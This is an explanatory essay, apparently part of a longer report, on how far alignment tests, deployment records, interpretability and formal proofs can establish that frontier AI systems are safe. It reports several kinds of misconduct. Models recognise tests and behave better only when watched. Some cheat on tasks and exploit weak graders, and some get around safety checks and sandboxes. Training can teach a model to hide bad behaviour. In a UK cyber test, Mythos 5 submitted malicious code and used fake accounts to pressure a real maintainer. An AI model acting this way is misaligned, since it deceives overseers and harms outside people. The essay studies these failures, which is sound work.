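Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, together with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon also considered this, writing in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

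A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and may go on to dismiss the idea. Calculating δ would also require knowing how often Mythos 5.2 has the same thought in ordinary work. But given this figure, we can't assume that the idea of a test rarely occurs to the model.

Anthropic looked for cases where the suspicion affected a decision. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that information,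 readers cannot adjust the audit's results for test awareness.

Anthropic got a more reassuring result when it put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low. It also reported that the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

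Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain a twelvefold drop. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 with a lower awareness score, so the extra awareness in Mythos 5.2 probably isn't what keeps its rate low. But the awareness that both models share could still account for much of the drop from Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognize evaluations.

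A direct way to find out whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior is to change only what the model believes about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and it covers only one task. It is still better evidence than the awareness scores that a belief about testing changed what a model did.

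The same author found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a set of such baited tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have weak grading, and it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Its low rate on the baited tasks may therefore overstate its honesty elsewhere.

A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse, so testers can't correct for its suspicion by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model take fewer covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognized a scenario as artificial. The effect, they said, "depends on what the model thinks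 the environment is for", and Gemini took more unethical actions when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking contest.

### How much a clean result is worth

Behavioral red-teaming means searching hard, before release, for inputs on which a model does something very bad, and then judging the model by the worst that turned up. Redwood Research bases its doubts about clean results on the Bayes factor, which measures how much a piece of evidence should change the odds. For a clean result, the Bayes factor is

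P(clean result | not scheming) / P(clean result | scheming).

Redwood gives the example of a developer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming and wants a procedure that would block 95% of schemers but only 10% of other models. The chance of releasing a schemer would then be 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The Bayes factor of a pass is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which Redwood rounds to 20. A factor of 18 raises the odds that the model is not scheming from 4:1 to 72:1.

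Redwood thinks red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2 but doubts it could reach 10. With a factor of 2, the odds that the model isn't scheming rise only to 8 to 1, which leaves an 11% chance that it is. Even a method that is right 90% of the time has a factor of only 9.

The arithmetic is correct. Because the top of the fraction is at most 1, the factor cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that a schemer would behave well throughout the tests. If that chance is 10%, the factor is at most 10, no matter how many tests there are. If each test independently had an even chance of catching a schemer, and other models always passed, five clean tests would give a factor of 32. But a schemer that passes one test because it recognized the test will probably recognize the next one too.

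The argument therefore depends on how likely a schemer is to pass every test. Redwood finds it plausible that a capable schemer could look as innocent as an honest model, either because it recognizes tests or because it misbehaves too rarely to be caught. The 2026 results support the claim about recognizing tests, but they also suggest that current models don't reliably hold back. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of runs when told that it was in a benchmark. A model with that failure rate would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing 100 independent runs. This was ordinary cheating on a task, not scheming, but a schemer would need far more consistent restraint to pass a large set of tests. Redwood thinks it fairly likely that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society will be capable of the necessary reasoning.

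Rare misbehavior is a problem mainly when a model handles millions of requests. Redwood points out that it matters much less when the model will have only a few chances to do great harm. If a model would take one such chance in ten, 10,000 realistic tests should produce about 1,000 failures.

Training against bad behavior can also weaken the evidence because, as with OpenAI's o3, a better score afterward may only mean that the model has learned to hide the behavior. That possibility raises the probability that a schemer passes, which lowers the Bayes factor of the new result. Developers still have good reasons to train on artificial examples, such as making models resist users who try to talk them into harmful behavior. Redwood adds that such training is also an easy way to improve a model's chances of passing, so companies have an incentive to use it and hide that they did.

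Redwood also doubts that outsiders could check the final judgment, because a developer will want to see all the evidence before deciding how much bad behavior is too much. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. He tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment from Mythos 5.2 is low.

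The factor of 2 is the weakest part of the case because it is a guess. Researchers could try to measure it by deliberately training models to scheme and counting how many pass the tests. Redwood replies that researchers would have to be very confident that these models resemble schemers that arise by accident. That is a fair objection to any precise estimate, including Redwood's own. The argument gives developers good reason not to rely on a clean result alone, but it doesn't show that the result is nearly worthless.

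### What a failure proves

A transcript of a model doing something harmful is much like a certificate. Anyone can read it and confirm what the model did, without assuming anything about how the testers chose the input. The transcript does not establish why the model did it.

Sometimes the reason a model misbehaves is fairly clear. Redwood imagines a model that gets an opportunity to escape and takes a series of deliberate, incriminating steps, including lying about what its code does. This would be extremely strong evidence of scheming. But a security hole in a program might be one of the strange mistakes that models also make.

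Searching harder for bad behavior can make finding it less informative. With enough effort, automated methods can find inputs that make almost any current model behave badly. If such a search succeeded on 95% of schemers and 90% of honest models, a success would favor scheming by a Bayes factor of only about 1.06. Redwood says nobody knows the success rate for honest models. Looking instead for coherent, goal-directed misbehavior may not solve this, because a search designed to find it may find it in an honest model too.

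In July 2026, UK AISI's tests produced failures that affected people outside the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute ran 122 hacking exercises with seven models on two simulated company networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 exercises. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

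*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation to examine whether the model could be excused because it thought everyone involved was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model had concluded that the situation was simulated.

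This recommendation makes sense because a model can wrongly conclude that it is being tested, as happened in July. A model that does harm whenever it believes nobody involved is real is dangerous whenever that belief is wrong. If a model suspects a test, that therefore weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a failure.

### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can copy the West Virginia researchers and test models on real work. OpenAI researchers did this in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had a new model write the next reply, and checked the replies for misbehavior. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then acted as if it had searched the web. They didn't have to anticipate this fault and write a scenario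 to test for it.

The method works less well for long tasks in which a model runs programs and uses websites, because the testers have to recreate everything the model might look at. Inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI auditing agents look for misbehavior.

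Ordinary conversations, though realistic, rarely give a model a chance to do what evaluators fear most, such as sabotaging safety research. Testers can add such a chance to a real task, but the addition may look artificial. Real conversations are therefore best for measuring common faults, such as falsely claiming to have searched the web, and less useful for rare and extreme ones.

### Testing ability instead of intent

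If a model could not do serious harm without someone noticing, its intentions would matter less. Redwood regards arguments of this kind as much stronger than arguments from behavioral red-teaming. It takes the same view of AI control, which means designing safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. Redwood recommends that a rushed but reasonable developer put three times as much effort into control techniques as into red-teaming.

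Ability is easier to test than intentions. Testers can remove a model's safeguards, train it on the task and tell it to try its best, but no such instruction would make a schemer reveal its intentions. Even so, an ability test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may also mean that the testers didn't bring the ability out or that the model was sandbagging.

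Anthropic's *Risk Report* relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The company concedes that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. A month later, the system card for Mythos 5.1 listed the model among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. The argument that a model is unable to do covert harm can be convincing for one model and fail for its successor, so developers have to renew it with each release.

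### Records of what models have done

Records from deployment involve no artificial scenarios, and the sample grows as people use the model. When employees used Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In each case, the model was trying to finish the user's task. The company found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. The 0.01% figure covers only the cases that the monitoring detected. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating in capability tests as lower bounds for the same reason.

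Searches of past records can miss serious cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The company found three by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, and one contained the fourth incident, which happened in January.

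Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. Recovering all four is reassuring, but four cases are too few to estimate how many the search might miss. The reviewing model was also from the same family as the models under investigation, so it could share their blind spots.

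In all four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The incidents therefore had real consequences, but they don't show how Claude would have acted if it had known the systems were real. After these disclosures and others about hacking tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

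Records also come too late to prevent the first failure. Volkswagen's cars had been in use for years before anyone measured their exhaust on the road. Redwood suggests combining records with tests by continuing to red-team throughout deployment, when testers no longer have to invent realistic inputs.

### Looking inside the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer of a model can plant misbehavior that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find. The theorem is about deliberate planting and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such hidden misbehavior. But it rules out an efficient behavioral test that works on every model.

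Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model, which may represent a test even when the model doesn't mention one. *Overview* reports that such an analysis of Mythos Preview found unspoken awareness of testing, and that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The analysis also found that internal states resembling positive emotions made the model deliberate less before it acted. Transcripts alone would probably not have revealed this effect.

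The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 also came from this kind of analysis, so it depends on accurate readouts and on the judge interpreting them correctly. A finding can be strong evidence if researchers then change the internal state and the behavior changes with it. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the tools may not detect every form a hidden aim could take.

Interpretability can still strengthen a clean behavioral result. If red-teaming gives a Bayes factor of 2 and an internal analysis gives a factor of 5, the combined factor is 10, provided that schemers that pass one test are no more likely than other schemers to pass the other. This condition is more plausible for two different methods than for two sets of scenarios, since recognizing a test does not by itself hide a model's internal states. It may still not hold, because the same training could affect both results.

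Outside evaluators can do this work only if developers give them access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues for such access because evaluation awareness makes behavioral tests less reliable. It cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluators to minimize the risk that a model deceives them during a test. The code also requires developers to include a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

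## Proposals to prove an AI system's actions safe

Instead of predicting how an AI system will behave, a developer could let it act only when a checker has confirmed that the action is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches of this kind, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
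- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes, with a certificate that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The SPARK proofs needed only a program and a specification, because they were about what the program computes. A proof that a chemical plant stays safe also needs a description of how the plant responds, which the world model provides. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

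### Keeping a vessel below 80 °C

Suppose that an AI system controls the temperature of a chemical reaction, and the vessel must never get hotter than 80 °C. Once a minute, the system chooses a setting u that heats or cools the vessel by up to 3 degrees. The reaction itself changes the temperature by an unpredictable amount w, which is never more than 2 degrees. The world model is

T_next = T + u + w, with −3 ≤ u ≤ 3 and w ≤ 2,

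and the specification is T ≤ 80 at every reading.

A small checker sits between the AI system and the equipment. It lets a setting through only if T + u + 2 ≤ 80, and otherwise applies full cooling. At 77 degrees, for example, the system can heat the vessel by at most 1 degree.

The proof works one minute at a time. Suppose the current temperature, T, is at most 80 degrees. If the checker lets the setting through, the next temperature is at most T + u + 2, which is at most 80. If it applies full cooling, the next temperature is at most 80 − 3 + 2 = 79. So a vessel that starts at 80 degrees or below never goes above 80.

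This proof does not depend on how the AI system chooses u. It holds even if the system is a badly trained network with a trillion weights or is trying to wreck the plant. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann describes a similar arrangement in which one certificate covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together.

In a more complicated system, people may be unable to work out by hand which states are safe. The certificate can then be a function B that assigns a number to every state. The checker must confirm that B is at most zero in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and that no permitted step leads from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is above zero. For the vessel, B = T − 80 is enough. Such a function is hard to find but can be much easier to check. For a power grid, Ammann suggests having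 AI train a neural network to serve as the certificate.

### What the temperature proof assumes

The proof is about the equation, and the real vessel may behave differently. If the reaction can add 4 degrees in a minute, the temperature can rise from 80 to 81 despite full cooling. The vessel can also overheat if the thermometer reads low, the cooling pump fails or the temperature peaks between readings.

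A designer can include some of these problems in the world model. If the thermometer may be wrong by up to 1 degree, the checker can require T + u + 3 ≤ 80 instead, and a similar proof works. If the 2-degree limit on w is only very likely to hold, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. For example, if the chance of exceeding the limit is at most one in a billion each minute, the chance of exceeding it at least once in a year is at most about 0.05%.

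But engineers measure such limits under ordinary conditions, and an adversarial AI system may be able to change those conditions. If the system also orders the ingredients, it could choose a mixture that heats up by 10 degrees a minute, and every setting it sent would still pass the check.

The specification also sets no lower limit on temperature, so the system could freeze the vessel and ruin every batch without breaking the rule.

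### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

A world model is easier to write when it only has to cover a company's own records. Meijer (2026), a designer of programming languages, proposes in the talk *Return of the Theorem* that an AI agent's plans be checked against formal business rules. Agents usually choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Under this proposal, the agent first writes its plan as a program, and nothing runs until a checker has shown that the plan obeys the rules.

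One of the talk's examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. To prevent this, the dealer would write down a floor price for each model and a rule against selling below it. The agent's plan describes a set of possible deals, each with a customer c, a model m and a price p. The plan is safe if

for every deal (c, m, p) in the plan, p ≥ floor(m).

An SMT solver, the kind of program that checks SPARK's proof obligations, searches for a deal that breaks the rule. It finds the $1 sale, so the checker rejects the plan and the agent has to write another. If no such deal exists, the plan can run. The same method can check whether a plan could send someone's typed text to a website or let a user act without permission.

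Meijer argues that agents should be "guilty until proven safe", because rejecting a good plan does little harm when the agent can quickly write another. However, an adversarial agent can also use these retries to search for gaps in the rule, although they won't help if the rule is well written. If the rule mentions only the price, for example, the agent could sell the car at the floor price and include a $20,000 gift voucher.

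The plan also has to be in a language the checker can analyze. Meijer rejects Python because importing a file runs code, and that code could even change what addition does. His own language, Universalis, reads much like English, and its programs have a simple logical meaning.

He calls the scheme "watertight" because the checker will reject a false proof from the model. This is true of the proof step if z3, the solver he names, is correct or supplies certificates like those in Philipp's verification farm. Translating the user's request into a formal specification is a greater weakness. If a model mistranslates the request, the proof can be valid for something the user didn't ask for.

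Other rules are hard to state formally at all. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of harmful advice. If a customer asks the dealer's agent whether to buy a particular car for towing a caravan, a checker can compare any towing capacity the agent states with the manufacturer's table. But whether the advice is harmful may also depend on the customer's savings, driving ability and alternatives, and no table covers all of that. The dealer could ask another language model to judge the advice, but that check wouldn't be sound.

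### Why the network itself is harder to verify

The vessel's checker and the plan checker examine what an AI system proposes to do. A proof about the system's neural network would instead cover every output the network could produce. Such proofs are possible for small networks.

Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Take a network with two such units,

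y = max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x),

where x is between 0 and 1, and suppose that someone wants to prove that y is never more than 0.6. A quick method finds the largest value of each unit separately. Each can reach ½, so y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak, because the two units are never positive at the same time. Splitting the problem at x = ½ solves this. In each half one unit is zero, so y is at most ½.

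Verifying a network with n units may require checking up to 2^n cases. Verification tools avoid most of these by splitting into cases only where quick bounds are not enough. In 2017, researchers at Stanford verified properties of networks for an experimental system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units, so up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. One property was that the network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

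By 2022, the annual competition for these tools included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the questions were narrow, such as whether small changes to certain pixels of one picture could change its label. A proof for one picture doesn't show how the classifier will label another.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis, argues that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds also warns against treating a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, not 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore be wrong about the model that actually runs.

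Faster tools would not solve the whole problem, because they need a formula for the property to prove, and nobody has a formula for "this model never deceives its users". Proving that a model's token probabilities are between 0 and 1 is easy but of little use for safety.

Researchers could instead turn part of what a network has learned into an ordinary program and verify that program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limits of this idea with the example of a physicist, who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the exact process they use to recognize their own mother. Many uses of neural networks are more like recognizing a face than steering a rocket.

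### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into work on such guarantees. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

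The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on applications. ARIA's intended areas included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA also set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning the gatekeepers would need.

ARIA canceled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million went into tools for writing and checking proofs.

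ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications in favor of cybersecurity, though teams already at work could finish their projects. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

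In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) invited teams to apply for £20 million in funding to prove important software secure with the help of AI. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent group attacks each sprint's results. ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Applications closed on July 1, 2026, so there has been little time for results.

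The earlier work has mostly produced foundations. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications and certificates, and at least seven had closed by September 2026. One applications team, which studies the supply of medicines, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems, but has not yet shown a supply chain run by an AI system whose actions are proved safe.

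ARIA changed course because AI advanced quickly and agreement looked unlikely, not because the proofs had failed. The change is therefore weak evidence against the technical idea. But the programme has lost its second phase and is due to end in 2027, so it will probably test that idea on physical systems much less than ARIA first planned.

### Whether the proofs are out of reach

The objection that networks are too large to verify applies to proofs about the network itself, not to the vessel's checker, whose proof doesn't involve the network's weights.

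Finding proofs for ordinary software has also become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Evidence also suggests that verified software can withstand determined attackers. Between 2012 and 2017, a program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, produced verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers failed to break it.

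Steve Omohundro, another of the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI, argues that a proof of safety exists for every safe system. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof of any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms. But the proof may be too long for anyone to find, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists if the system's safety depends on a fact about the world that the axioms leave out.

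### A bridge built to fall

Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that proofs will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Developers might do better to work directly on what could go wrong and why.

Omohundro replies that engineers already build bridges that last for centuries, using rules and equations whose limits they understand. An AI system could supply a design with a Lean proof that the design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the system.

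Another critic answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and look for conditions the rules don't cover, just as the AI system in the vessel example could choose a dangerous mixture. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice isn't enough against powerful AI and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Even if such a proof is sound, people still have to judge whether the class includes everything a real adversary could do.

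They also discussed the 2024 disaster in Baltimore, where a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six people. A critic pointed out that a model of the ship at the level of basic physics would be impossibly complicated, while a proof based on a circuit diagram would be trivial because power sources never fail in the diagram. Omohundro replied that designers can't prevent every physical failure but can limit its probability and the damage it does. This is a good answer for accidents, because engineers can collect data on how often generators fail, but those data don't show how often a saboteur would make one fail.

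In response to the worry about complexity, Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model needs only the details that matter for the specification. It can also be deliberately pessimistic. The model of the vessel, for example, assumes the worst allowed value of w every minute without explaining the chemistry. But too much pessimism can make a proof impossible. If the assumed limit on w were 4 degrees instead of 2, full cooling could no longer guarantee safety.

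AI systems can also learn world models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyze formally and whose error is measured. But Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. A model might predict almost perfectly under ordinary conditions and still be wrong under the rare conditions an adversary would bring about.

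Ammann recommends checking the world model's predictions against what happens while the system runs. If the vessel warms by 5 degrees during a minute of full cooling, the model is clearly wrong and the operators should shut the plant down. This helps when the first wrong prediction leads to little damage, but it is much less useful when the first one leads to an explosion.

The objections to world models therefore matter most when an AI system can affect many things that its model leaves out. They matter less for a closed process with a few well-measured inputs, if the system cannot alter the conditions the proof assumes.

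### Defining what is safe

Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes a paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro for proposing that DNA synthesis machines verify that the DNA they make is safe for people. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Verification would need both a world model and a specification, but nobody can predict everything that a new sequence would do in the body, and "safe for people" has no formal definition.

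Omohundro says that in the near term he wants proofs of mundane facts, such as where a component came from or whether a computation was done correctly, rather than judgments about which DNA is safe. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that its software makes only sequences on an approved list. Such a proof is realistic, but biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

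Ammann expects that as AI does more of the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It also funds research on who should decide how much risk is acceptable, a question that can't be settled by proof.

Ammann leaves open how much the approach depends on well-behaved AI. An untrusted system can safely search for proofs, but if it also drafts the world model, it could write w ≤ 2 for a reaction that sometimes adds 4 degrees. A proof checker would not detect the error, so someone who understands the reaction has to catch it.

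### Whether people would use it

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that explicitly written software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers who rely only on provable software will fall behind. A further objection is that a tool that only gives advice easily becomes an agent, because someone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and have a robot carry it out.

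Such a person could put a checker inside the loop, but nothing forces them to. Even a perfect gatekeeper can't protect against an AI system that someone runs without one. ARIA's original plan depended on broad agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, and the agency now considers timely agreement less likely.

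## How much of frontier AI's work can be checked completely

A gatekeeper can only enforce rules that somebody has written down. The eight cases so far differ in how much their rules covered, what users had to trust, and how much room that left an adversary:

| Case | Work checked | Specification | What users have to trust | What an adversary could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT certificates | An "unsatisfiable" answer | The formula | The checker, and the translation of the problem into a formula | Exploit a bug in the checker, or solve the wrong problem |
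| Proofs of inference | The computation behind a model's reply | The committed weights and the prompt | The verifier's code and the cryptography | Break the cryptography, or let the committed model give a bad answer |
| Collatz disproof | A Lean proof | The negation of the conjecture | Lean's kernel, which had a bug | Get any false statement accepted |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Mathlib's statement and its definitions | The kernels, and the people who read the statement | Find a proof that exploits a bug in every kernel at once |
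| SPARK software | Code, on every input | Mostly the absence of run-time errors | GNATprove, its solvers, the compiler and the specifications | Return wrong results that no specification forbids, or leak secrets through timing |
| Coding benchmarks | Code, on the tested inputs | None beyond the tests | That untested inputs behave like tested ones | Misbehave on any untested input |
| Alignment tests | Behavior in chosen scenarios | The testers' judgment | That the model acts in use as it does in tests | Recognize tests and behave well only there |
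| Guaranteed safe AI | Each proposed action | A safety rule and a world model | The world model, the sensors and the equipment | Create conditions that the world model leaves out |

### Conditions for a complete check

If a sound checker accepts a piece of work, people can rely on it without trusting the AI system that made it, provided that four conditions hold:

- Someone has written a formal specification.
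- People can judge the specification more easily than the work itself.
- The AI system or another program can produce a certificate at a reasonable cost.
- The harm people fear would violate the specification.

Coding benchmarks and alignment tests lack a formal specification, so testers can only look at examples.

Some specifications take much more effort to judge than others. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is far shorter than any proof of it would be, and in Philipp's verification farm a person had to review only about one line for every 26 that the agents wrote. But VeriContest's specifications are nearly as long as its programs, so reviewing them may save little effort over reading the code.

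Cost used to rule out most proofs, but AI systems can now write many of them cheaply.

The condition that the harm would violate the specification is easy to overlook. A proof of inference, for example, meets the other three conditions but doesn't protect against harm when the right model gives bad advice.

### A web app with a few proofs

RealWorld is an exercise for comparing programming languages and tools. Programmers build a blogging site with user accounts, articles and comments, and the site must pass two official test suites. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a version written entirely in Lean, almost all of it by Claude Code. Its server code has 1,033 lines, fewer than the TypeScript (1,267), Go (1,371) and C# (2,396) versions that the author compared it with.

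The post imitates a mathematics paper. Its "Theorem 1" is that a RealWorld implementation exists in Lean, and it defines an implementation as a program that passes two test suites. One suite sends requests to the server and checks the replies, and the other clicks through the pages in a real browser. The "proof" consists of building the site and running both suites. So the evidence that the whole site works is a sampled test, even though every line is in a language designed for proofs.

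The post gives the label "proposition" to the few things that Lean proves, and Lean rechecks them every time the code builds. Code that no theorem covers is only as reliable as its tests. The author is particularly wary of the connections to the database and the password-hashing software, which are written in C, because Lean can't examine C code. Suppose no theorem covers comment deletion. A handler that deleted the whole site when it received one particular comment number would pass both test suites unless a test happened to use that number.

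Ten of the app's eleven libraries come from one programmer, Paul Butcher, and several include proofs. Butcher, in *A complete production webapp in Lean*, lists what Lean proves about another app, a to-do list with sign-in and an AI assistant:

- The app never crashes with an internal error or loops forever.
- Every page is well-formed HTML.
- An AI agent without permission to write can't reach any tool that changes anything.
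- Data encoded in certain standard formats decodes to the original.

These theorems rule out some common security holes and would hold even if an adversary had written the code. But they don't guarantee that a task stays on the list until the user removes it. Even a narrow property can take several theorems. In *Formally verified CRUD*, Butcher proves that a function neutralizes dangerous characters in text that users type, but notes that the pages are safe only if the rest of the code calls the function wherever it should.

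Systems software is a better candidate for complete proofs. *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes a lock client, a program that stops several computers from doing the same job at once. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, spent about three hours on it, and the coding agent Kiro worked for about a day. Brooker never read the implementation but expects it to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else in a 30-year career.

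The program's core decides who holds the lock and does no communication of its own. Brooker used tools to translate the core's Rust code into Lean, then proved in Lean that it never crashes and handles time limits correctly. A proof about a model of the protocol shows that, for any number of clients, no two ever both believe they hold a valid lock. A separate exhaustive search of a small case with two clients covered 10,198,126 states.

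The other part of the program communicates with Amazon's databases. Brooker tested it with unit tests and simulations that inject failures, and assumed that the real databases behave as specified. Brooker also changed the code and the model to confirm that the proofs and tests would fail, which guards against a proof that establishes nothing. The effort makes sense for a component that many other programs depend on, but Brooker wouldn't require it for most business software.

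### What people ask AI to do

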